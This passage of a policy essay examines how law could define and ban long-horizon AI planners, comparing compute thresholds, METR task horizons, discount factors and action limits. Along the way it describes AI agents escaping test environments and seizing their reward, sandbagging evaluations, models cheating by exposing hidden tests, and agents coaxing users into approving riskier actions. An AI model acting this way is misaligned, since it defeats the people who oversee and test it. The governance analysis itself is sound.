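after *t* years. It will take 10²⁵ when *t* = 1/log₁₀ *g*. Barnett reports estimates of *g* that range from 3 to 60. The table applies four rates from that range.

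| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | FLOP needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

Even at the slowest rate, a fixed compute line would be about ten times too high after two years. These estimates are for reaching a general level of capability, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as breaking out of a sealed test environment, might fall faster or more slowly.

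A legislature could write a falling threshold into the law, but it would have to guess how fast the threshold should fall. If it assumed a factor of 3 a year and the true factor was 16, the threshold after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP when it should have been 3.9 × 10²³, almost thirty times lower. If it guessed too high a rate, it would forbid systems no more dangerous than those it had allowed at the start. Because a falling threshold also treats old and new methods alike, it could make it illegal to repeat a harmless training run from three years earlier.

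One way round this is to define the line by performance. Pistillo and Villalobos mention an early draft of California's SB 1047 bill that covered any model its developer could reasonably expect to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. The final version replaced this wording with plain numbers. The draft's threshold would have stayed relevant as algorithms improved, but developers would have had to predict performance before training, and two honest developers might disagree.

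Lowering the line also weakens the advantages of regulating by compute. At 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator might supervise a handful of firms, but at 10²² there would be many more, some of them small. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible eventually if progress continues, for example if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Existing models are already spreading to ordinary hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* predicts that the leading models' capabilities will usually spread within a year to models that anyone can run without restrictions. A line at the level of today's best models would therefore come too late.

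Restrictions on compute might slow this decay, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms (*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, 2025). A ban that applied only to finished training runs would not have this effect, because researchers could still run those experiments.

### A better model from less training

Sometimes a newer and stronger model is trained with less compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the stronger GPT-5.

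The explanation is how OpenAI divided its compute between pre-training, which teaches a model to predict text, and post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning. Until recently, most developers used about a hundred times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. New techniques for teaching models to reason, which appeared around September 2024, let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold without losing performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training can get the same result with $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training.

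In that illustration, the total cost falls from $202 million to $22 million, but the share of post-training rises from 1% to 9%. This shift matters for a ban on planners because the saving comes from imitation, which Cohen considers safe, while the remaining training includes the reinforcement learning that worries him. A rule that counts only total compute would treat the cheaper model as less dangerous. Cohen spoke of estimating the "training regime" as well as the resources, so regulators could set a separate, lower limit for reinforcement learning, perhaps counting only runs with long episodes.

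Epoch AI expected the exception to be brief. Expanding post-training cost little while it was a small part of the budget, but at the rate it was growing, tripling it would soon cost almost as much as tripling everything. Epoch AI therefore expected developers to go back to using more compute, and thought GPT-6 would probably need more than GPT-4.5. That would restore the general trend, but compute would still be an imprecise measure of capability. Most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, Epoch AI found. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than that and did not clearly outperform them.

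What counts as "training compute" is also unsettled. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and it is unclear whether the compute used to train the large model should count towards the smaller model's total. Most legal thresholds also exclude compute used for failed attempts and experiments, though Epoch AI thinks that including it makes the total for developing GPT-5 higher than for GPT-4.5.

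Developers could use such gaps on purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using an existing model as a teacher can reduce the compute needed to train a new one by up to about ten times, and that enlarging an existing model instead of starting again saves between 20% and 76%. They propose that regulators add these savings back when calculating whether a model exceeds the threshold. They would also count fine-tuning compute once it exceeds 15% of the compute used for the original training. But fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pre-training, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so this rule would miss much of it.

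### Moving the work to inference

A developer can also use less compute to train a model and let it use more while it runs. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute usually makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times the normal amount can make up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute. They warn that these figures come from experiments designed for other purposes.

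Suppose a firm trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, and makes up the difference in capability by using a thousand times more compute on each answer, 10¹⁸ FLOP instead of 10¹⁵. The firm could produce about a hundred million answers before the extra inference used more compute than the smaller training run had saved. A popular chatbot might reach that number quickly, so its owner would do better to train a larger model. But a firm that wanted only a few very good ten-year plans would save almost all the compute, and its model would be a hundred times below a line set at 10²⁶ FLOP of training.

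Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the European, American and British thresholds, including one since revoked, attached no obligation to inference. An obvious remedy would be to limit it too. Osogami gives four reasons why a cap on inference compute would not be enough:

1. Researchers know much less about how abilities grow with inference than with training. The gain depends on the method, the model and the difficulty of the task, so a regulator would not know where to put the cap.
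2. Several firms can run the same agent on the same problem, perhaps without knowing of one another. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a catastrophic shortcut, 200 firms with one run each have about an 18% chance that at least one of them finds it, though every firm is within the cap.
3. It is often unclear where one run ends and the next begins. An agent can save its half-finished plan to a file, stop, and continue from the file the next day, or another agent can pick it up.
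4. Agents that retrain themselves on the results of slow search blur the line between inference and training, and their later runs need little compute.

Careful drafting could deal with some of these objections. A law could add up all the inference used on one project, as tax authorities add up payments that a business has split to stay below a limit, and it could count retraining on an agent's own results as training. The other two objections are harder to meet, because a limit on each firm can't control the total across firms that don't know of one another, and better drafting can't supply the missing measurements.

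Monitoring inference might still be useful. Barnett notes that if dangerous amounts of inference require a lot of hardware, they may be possible only in large data centres that governments could already be watching. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control inference and found that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. However, these 15 are ready to use only if the company running the model cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against a company or agency with the resources of a state. Osogami concludes that regulators should limit how long agents act without human intervention, instead of how much they compute.

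### Errors in both directions

Every one of these criteria would forbid some harmless planners and permit some dangerous ones.

| Criterion | When can a regulator apply it? | Harmless planners it may forbid | Dangerous planners it may permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Large models that are inefficient or do only one thing | Efficient models, and small ones that rely on long inference |
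| Inference compute | While the system runs | Wasteful or very busy systems | Retrained agents that need little inference, and many small runs |
| Tested abilities | After at least some training | Able agents that would never try to escape | Agents that hide an ability or gain it from later fine-tuning |
| Estimated risk | At any stage, but unreliably | Systems whose risk the estimate exaggerates | Systems whose developers underestimate the risk |

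Developers could exploit weaknesses in both compute and risk thresholds. They can use less compute in training to stay below a compute threshold, and Koessler and colleagues fear that risk thresholds would encourage them to produce artificially low risk estimates.

Sara Hooker, a prominent critic of compute thresholds, calls hard-coded ones "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Ansari considers such thresholds necessary as a first screen but not sufficient. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly treats compute as a trigger for closer scrutiny, such as reports and evaluations. Osogami wants a different rule but accepts that there is currently no better way to assess existential risk than training compute.

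But when a compute line serves as a first filter, nobody examines the systems below it, a drawback that the filter's defenders tend to overlook. Suppose a compute line misses 20% of dangerous planners and catches 30% of harmless ones, while ability tests miss 20% and wrongly fail 10%, and the errors are independent. If regulators test only the systems above the line and forbid those that fail, they wrongly forbid 3% of harmless planners but miss 36% of dangerous ones. If they instead forbid every system that is above the line or fails the tests, they miss only 4% of dangerous planners but wrongly forbid 37% of harmless ones. Regulators who use the filter can reduce the number of dangerous planners it misses by setting the line low.

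A low capability line is much more tolerable if crossing it triggers only reporting and testing than if it triggers a ban. A legislature could therefore set two lines, a low one for reporting and testing and a higher one for Cohen's ban. Inspectors would then test agents that fall between the lines, which are probably too weak to escape, and use each result to improve the estimate of where the upper line should go.

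## Measuring how long a horizon is

Compute limits and lists of abilities help to decide whether an agent is dangerously capable. A legislature also has to decide when an agent's horizon is long, and the obvious way is to write a number of hours into the law. Those hours could measure how far ahead the system's objective reaches (its planning horizon), how long a task it can finish (its task horizon, counted in the time a skilled person would need), or how long it runs unattended. Three imaginary systems show how widely these measures can differ for the same system.

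| System | Planning horizon | Task horizon | Unattended running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that compares pension plans | Forty years | One hour of an actuary's work | One minute |
| A coding agent whose only reward comes when its finished program passes the tests | Forty minutes | Sixteen hours of a programmer's work | Forty minutes |
| An agent that sorts a factory's alarms one by one | A few seconds | One minute of an operator's work | A year |

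An eight-hour limit on planning horizon would cover the pension program, one on task horizon would cover the coding agent, and one on running time would cover the alarm sorter.

Running time and task horizon also differ in real agents. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude could work by itself for more than 30 hours and build an entire workplace chat app. METR put the task horizon of that model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at under two hours. The two claims are compatible because a task horizon measures how difficult a task is. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people, but they can also spend many hours on a task without doing it well.

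### Discounting and the effective horizon

The argument for a ban depends mainly on the planning horizon, because an agent has a reason to seize control of its reward only if it values what it would gain afterwards. The simplest planning horizon is a fixed number of steps, after which nothing counts. Many reinforcement learners instead use a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a reward for every step of delay. The agent then maximises

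*r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …*

The weights add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. If γ is 0.99, the effective horizon is 1/0.01, or 100 steps. An endless reward of 1 per step is then worth as much as 100 steps of the same reward without discounting. If γ is 0.999, the effective horizon is 1,000 steps, so a small increase in γ can make the horizon ten times as long.

How long a hundred steps last depends on the agent. They last one second for a robot that adjusts its motors a hundred times a second, an hour and forty minutes for a coding agent that issues one command a minute, and more than three months for a program that orders a shop's stock once a day. A law would therefore have to measure the horizon in time, by multiplying the effective horizon in steps by the duration of a step. Otherwise, a developer could group ten commands into one step, leave γ at 0.99,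 and make the agent plan ten times further ahead without changing the reported horizon.

Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count. With γ at 0.99, about 37% of the total weight falls after the hundredth step, and a reward of a million a thousand steps away is worth about 43 now. But if no reward can exceed 1 per step, everything after the thousandth step is worth at most about 0.004 in total. Limiting the size of rewards therefore makes a limit on γ much more effective.

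Discounting changes the earlier calculation about taking control only slightly. With the same rewards of 0.8 and 1 a day, the same 30-day delay and 5% chance of failure, and one step per day, the attempt pays if

*0.95 × γ³⁰ > 0.8*,

which requires γ to be above about 0.994, or an effective horizon of about 175 days. At 0.99 a day, the agent would do better to keep working.

Some training runs use no discount. The developer sets γ to 1 and ends each episode at a fixed point, so the length of the episode becomes the planning horizon. An inspector can read γ and the episode length from the training code before the run begins, which is a considerable advantage in enforcing a ban on building such agents. However, the finished system may not plan exactly that far ahead, and the inspector can't tell from these numbers whether it could carry out its plans.

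### How METR measures a task horizon

The best-known measurements of task horizons come from METR. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as possible, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the task counts as √(2 × 8), or 4 hours. When METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates from experts or times from its own quality checks.
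3. It connects the model to a scaffold and runs it six times on each task, up to a limit on time and tokens. Reviewers then check for runs that succeeded by cheating.
4. It fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
5. It finds the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve can be written as

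*P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)*,

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points imply a *β* of about 0.58, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.5. If the curve held that far, the 99% horizon would be under seven seconds. METR does not report 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

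A 50% horizon of two hours describes a model's average success on two-hour tasks, and its chance of success can vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems done in a row as one hour-long task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share the work, so doing them does not lengthen a model's horizon. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault.

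### An eight-hour limit

A law that forbade agents with a task horizon above eight hours would have to state the success rate at which the horizon is measured. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, has a horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, but only about 3 hours at 80%, or 4 hours on Naam's reading of the chart. It would therefore be illegal if the law used the 50% rate and legal if it used 80%. The choice of success rate would matter more than most changes to the number of hours.

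An agent with only one chance to escape needs to be reliable, which favours the 80% figure. But an agent that can try repeatedly without being caught needs much less reliability. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. A legislature worried about agents that run as thousands of copies might therefore choose a success rate well below 50%.

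Another drawback of the 80% horizon is that it can fall when a model gets better at tasks it could do only 20% of the time (METR, 2026). METR fits a single curve with two parameters, so extra successes on long tasks flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 80% at a shorter length. Under a legal limit on the 80% horizon, a developer could therefore bring a forbidden model back within the law by making it better at the hardest tasks.

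### Counting the successes of a model that cheats

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rules. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same scaffold. In one task it used intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways, which would give these results under a 16-hour limit.

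| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 16-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Legal |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Illegal |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Illegal |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Based on other evidence, METR believed the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones.

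Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company that wants to know how much useful work a model can do, but less sense for a ban on agents that might escape human control, because finding a flaw in a test environment is one of the abilities an agent would need to escape. But counting every trick as a success would credit the model with 20 hours of programming when it had only found the answer. A regulator would do better to score the ability to do the task and the ability to find flaws separately. METR also found that cheating rates can depend on the wording of the prompts and instructions, so the law would have to specify these too, or leave them to a regulator with the power to change them.

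### Few long tasks and wide intervals

METR's method needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). As models succeed at more of the longest tasks, the data no longer place an upper bound on their ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimate of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. If the law set a limit at 8 or 16 hours, a court could not confidently say whether the model exceeded it, because both values fall within that interval. David Rein of METR warned people to take the description "extremely noisy" literally.

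A regulator could handle this uncertainty by applying the limit to the top of the interval instead of the central estimate. Under a 16-hour limit, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol would then both be illegal, GPT-5.6 Sol even by METR's standard method. This follows Cohen's principle that the developer should bear the uncertainty. But a poor set of tests could then make a weak model illegal, so developers would need the right to pay for better tests.

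With so few long tasks, developers could also influence the result through training. *How to game the METR plot* points out that, when it was published, only 14 tasks fell in the length range that mattered for the leading models, and one or two more successes would raise the measured horizon significantly. Most were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning tasks, for which a company can buy similar training material. A legal limit would instead give developers a reason to seek a lower score, which they could get by leaving those kinds of task out of training and letting customers add that training later.

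METR has been adding longer tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January 2026, its estimates for individual models changed by up to 57%, although most stayed within the old confidence intervals. In November it added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimated would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people on one of the new tasks, which was to score philosophical arguments. Calibrating long tasks takes a lot of work, since timing three people on a month-long project requires three months of skilled labor and produces one data point.

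The tests also lag behind new models. Thezvi's *AI #197* identifies GPT 6.2 Astra as the latest leading model by early December 2026, so Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol were no longer the newest systems a law would have to classify. When test results are missing, some forecasters extrapolate from other scores. Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd derived this estimate from Anthropic's internal capability index, and it would be weak evidence in a dispute over whether a particular model was legal.

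### Whose hours?

The human times are uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without treating these times as exact. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a model measured at 8 hours might really be at 3.5 or 18. METR's average also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

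METR's testers have about five years' relevant experience on average but know little about the particular project. METR compares them to a new employee or a freelance contractor. Someone who already knows the code could be much quicker, perhaps ten times quicker by one estimate that Naam mentions. A statute would have to specify which kind of person it means, because a task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take someone who knows the code less than one.

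A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent a larger or smaller gain in ability, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A legislature that set its limit at a tenth of the danger level could not assume that this margin always represented the same amount of progress.

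### Software tasks and other work

Nearly all of METR's tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. An agent might have a horizon of days in programming but minutes in negotiation, and it would be classified as a very long-horizon agent under a law that based the measurement only on programming.

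The tests also leave out much that makes real work difficult. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or threaten humanity. He cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which includes automatic scoring, no other agents to cooperate or compete with, and few penalties for mistakes. These omissions matter for a ban because an agent trying to escape would face people working against it, and one mistake could end the attempt. But Witkin's conclusion goes too far, since long software tasks test some of the abilities an agent would need to break into computers.

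Companies' records of real work give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The 50% horizon for this work was therefore probably no more than a few hours. Naam estimates that the 80% horizon is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for badly specified tasks, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times too high for OpenAI, which implies a benchmark figure of almost nine hours. If the law limited the 80% horizon to eight hours, OpenAI's agents would exceed the limit when measured by the benchmark but fall far below it when measured by the company's own records.

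Those records would not make a better legal measure by themselves, because the company chooses the tasks and estimates their length, and its researchers may stop giving agents tasks that the agents usually fail. A regulator could still use the records to check whether a benchmark still reflected how agents perform in actual work.

### Deliberate underperformance and late measurement

A capable planner could score below a legal limit on purpose, especially if it recognised the test. METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning and concluded that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). METR also found many cases of cheating in that review. The review relied on OpenAI giving METR access to the model's reasoning and answering a list of questions about it, so a statute would have to guarantee similar access. It would also have to guarantee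 the tester's independence. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR cautioned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A more basic problem is that METR can evaluate a model only after it has been built, and then needs at least one to two weeks, whereas Cohen wants regulators to decide before anyone builds it. A regulator could estimate the next model's horizon from the previous model's, but with a confidence interval as wide as Opus 4.6's, the estimate would be very uncertain even before accounting for any changes the developer makes.

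### A limit eight times above the frontier

If task horizons double every *T* months, a limit set *k* times above the best existing model lasts

*T × log₂ k*

months before a model reaches it. Eight is three doublings, so with a doubling time of four months, a limit eight times above the frontier lasts one year. Starting from the 16 hours of Mythos Preview, it would be 128 hours, or more than three working weeks. METR considered anything above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, so regulators would have been setting a limit that they had no dependable way to measure.

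Estimates of the doubling time depend on the period measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, with a possible acceleration from 2024. At that rate, the eightfold limit would last 21 months. METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, at which rate the limit would last less than nine months. ErnestScribbler found that treating the human times differently changed the doubling time by less than 10%, even though it changed the horizons a great deal. An error that makes every task seem twice as long shifts the whole trend upwards without changing its slope. But if METR recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, the slope could be wrong too, and ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data.

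The pace may also change. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so cheaply. However, METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in pace (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez) suggests that horizons might instead grow faster. If their growth also doubled in pace, a four-month doubling time would become two months and the eightfold limit would last six months. This is very uncertain, because the estimate comes from other test scores, and Anthropic had the most important evidence removed from the public version, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports.

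A limit that models reach within a year can still be a good one. If agents became dangerous at 128 hours, the ban should take effect when they got there. Unlike a compute limit, a horizon limit would not become too lenient as algorithms improved, since it measures what the agent can do. But regulators would have only that year to hire inspectors, build tests for month-long tasks and settle disputes about scoring. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that most of the safety practices it recommends take more than two years to prepare.

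Clymer and colleagues use task length more modestly. They suggest that developers track whether agents can do work that takes human researchers weeks, how much code the agents write, and how helpful staff find them. Developers would strengthen security and control as these indicators rise. They call their thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". An uncertain measurement does less harm here, because a mistake makes safeguards arrive somewhat early or late rather than making a product illegal. A law could similarly use the task horizons of existing models to decide when inspections begin, and have inspectors judge the next system's planning horizon from its discount factor, step length and training episodes.

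## Limiting autonomous action or agency instead of planning ability

A regulator could also restrict what an agent may do without human involvement, instead of limiting its planning ability. Osogami would cap the number of consecutive actions an agent may take before a human intervenes. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) would limit agency itself, which they hope to measure and adjust within the large language model (LLM) that runs the agent.

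Autonomy and agency can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. A program that does calculations in the background all day, with only a calculator as a tool, has high autonomy and low agency. Giving an agent many tools but having it ask its user before acting results in more agency and less autonomy. Developers choose how much autonomy to allow, since they can design the same model with the same tools to consult its user at every step or never. Limits on autonomy might therefore let people use capable planners that a ban on building them would forbid.

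### Longer sequences, one action at a time

Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. Formally, a sequence is strongly acceptable if every sequence within a small distance *ε* of it is at least acceptable. In the simplest version, distance is the difference in length and *ε* is one action. If all sequences of *T* − 1 actions are strongly acceptable, then all sequences of *T* actions are acceptable, and agents may take *T* actions in a row. For example, good evidence that all sequences of 999 actions are strongly acceptable would justify a limit of 1,000.

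The regulator could not immediately raise the limit to 1,001 actions. Sequences of 1,000 actions would at first count only as acceptable, and the regulator would need evidence that they are strongly acceptable before raising the limit again. Without that requirement, the rule would eventually permit sequences of any length.

The step from *T* − 1 to *T* assumes that a single action cannot cause a catastrophe if the world is in a strongly acceptable state when the agent takes it, and that a sequence of *T* − 1 actions leaves the world in such a state. Osogami accepts that neither assumption holds for every set of actions. An agent that could launch a nuclear weapon would violate the first, so developers must exclude such actions from the set.

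Researchers studying safe agents more often ask whether an action is safe in a particular situation. Osogami instead asks whether a sequence of actions is safe, because an agent can record its own actions, but nobody can list, let alone observe, every feature of the world that might matter to human extinction. The sequence then has to be safe from any normal starting point. Osogami suggests that the starting point may matter little, since some random processes settle into the same pattern wherever they begin, but admits that the real world rarely behaves like this. Extinction is an obvious exception because it is permanent.

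### What the developer submits

Osogami would count only a designated set of actions, such as calls to other software and contact with machines or people. Writing a single word or taking a step of internal reasoning would not count. The billing agent from earlier might reason for an hour and then edit one file, which would be one action. A developer would submit three items to the regulator:

- **Action space:** the actions the agent may take on its own.
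- **Autonomy limit:** the longest sequence it may take before a human intervenes, with an explanation of how to count.
- **Safety evidence:** test results and operating records for shorter sequences.

The regulator would then decide whether the developer may deploy the agent. An agent that only writes documents could have a different limit from one that operates machinery. On reaching the limit, the agent would stop or continue under a person's careful supervision. Osogami suggests building the limit into the agent's objective, so that it either finishes in time or shuts itself down. A counter in the scaffold seems more dependable, because it would work whatever the agent's objective turned out to be.

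Osogami expects and intends the procedure to slow the growth of autonomy, but developers will probably resist it. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes an agent whose designers wrote a rule to end long sequences, then switched it off after finding that tasks of more than 15 steps succeeded 97.4% of the time. That figure comes from one deployment and measures success rather than safety, but a company with similar records would have a commercial reason to ask for a higher limit.

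### Three million clean runs

Suppose each run independently ends in a serious failure with probability *p*. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about

*3/n*.

After *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. A thousand clean runs therefore show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%, and certifying a rate below one in a million takes about three million.

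A popular agent could complete three million runs. At one action a second, three million runs of 1,000 actions would take a single copy about 95 years, but 10,000 copies could finish in three and a half days. Repeating this for every length from 1 to 1,000 would take three billion runs, so a regulator would probably raise the limit in larger steps. That makes it less plausible that each new limit is only a small change from the last.

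One in a million is also far too high a rate for a catastrophe. At a million runs a day, it would allow one catastrophe a day on average. To keep the chance of any catastrophe below about 1% over the next billion runs, the rate would have to be below 10⁻¹¹. Showing that would take 300 billion clean runs, three hundred times as many as the deployment itself. Since a clean record therefore cannot be enough, regulators would also have to count milder and more frequent failures, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, and estimate how often these could lead to something worse.

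The bound applies only to sequences that the tested agent tends to choose. If an agent has 50 possible actions, there are about 10¹⁷ ten-action sequences, and three million runs sample almost none of them. Osogami wants the rule to apply no matter how developers build the agent, but an agent with a different objective may choose sequences that no earlier agent tried, so it would need its own evidence.

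### Waiting, bundling and starting again

Osogami notes that an agent might behave harmlessly until a date by which it expects to be in use. A limit on actions does little to prevent this, because waiting may not count as an action. The agent can also save its harmful action for last. Suppose an agent that manages a firm's payments spends 999 actions gaining access to accounts and empties them with the thousandth. The second assumption is false here, because the first 999 actions left the firm in an unsafe state, but an inspector who had watched only shorter runs might have seen nothing wrong. Adding a time limit would restrict waiting but not this kind of preparation.

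One action can also contain many others. A coding agent can write a script that performs a thousand operations and start it with a single command. Osogami describes agents that retrain themselves to perform in one step what used to take many, but does not explain how to count their actions.

The requirement that every action be safe offers some protection. Osogami says that an agent is not fit for deployment if its actions are so open-ended that nobody can establish that they are all safe. Strictly applied, that would rule out today's coding agents, because the action "run this program" can do almost anything a computer can. If regulators accepted that action as safe, the requirement would restrict very little. They could instead treat what the program does as the action, rather than the command that starts it. This would fit *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which defines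 an agent's action space as whatever it can reach through its tools, permissions and connections.

Osogami's objection to limits on inference compute is that nobody can say where one run ends and the next begins. The same objection applies to action limits, because another copy of the agent could take over the job and start its own count of actions at zero.

### Approval as a formality

Requiring a person to approve an agent's actions achieves little if that person approves everything. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these requests are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic points out, so the high rate alone is not evidence of carelessness.

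Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, according to the blog Hyrax, which summarises Anthropic's data. They blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, a problem Anthropic's engineers had already described as "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. An automatic classifier blocked 89%, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was replacing manual approval with the classifier by default on several plans, so it had an interest in the result.

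A stricter action limit could make this worse. A job of 10,000 actions produces about 100 requests for approval if the limit is 100 actions, but about ten if the limit is 1,000. If attention falls as it did in those tests, the person would review each request less carefully when there are a hundred. It may be better for the agent to stop less often and for the person to examine its plan and record each time. Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, although they may also disagree with plans more often.

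A regulator could let a classifier review the agent's actions, but the limit would then no longer guarantee human involvement. Feng and colleagues also warn that a misaligned agent could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. This danger grows with the agent's capability, so user approval is least reliable for the systems the proposed ban covers.

### Certifying the user's role

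Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. As the agent's autonomy increases, the user goes from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. An operator directs the work and does the long-term planning, while an observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. They propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the developer renew the certificate after changing the agent's tools or environment.

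To measure an agent's level of autonomy, testers would first let it work alone, then add more help in each round until it reached a set success rate. The least help it needed would determine its level. But this partly measures capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. A very capable agent designed to ask permission at every step might still succeed alone if the test allowed it to, and would then receive the highest level. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) finds that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) finds that the field has no standard way to measure degrees of autonomy.

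The levels can also exaggerate differences in risk. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money on its own with one that needs a simple approval first. The second has a lower level of autonomy, but the risks are similar.

### Several agents at once

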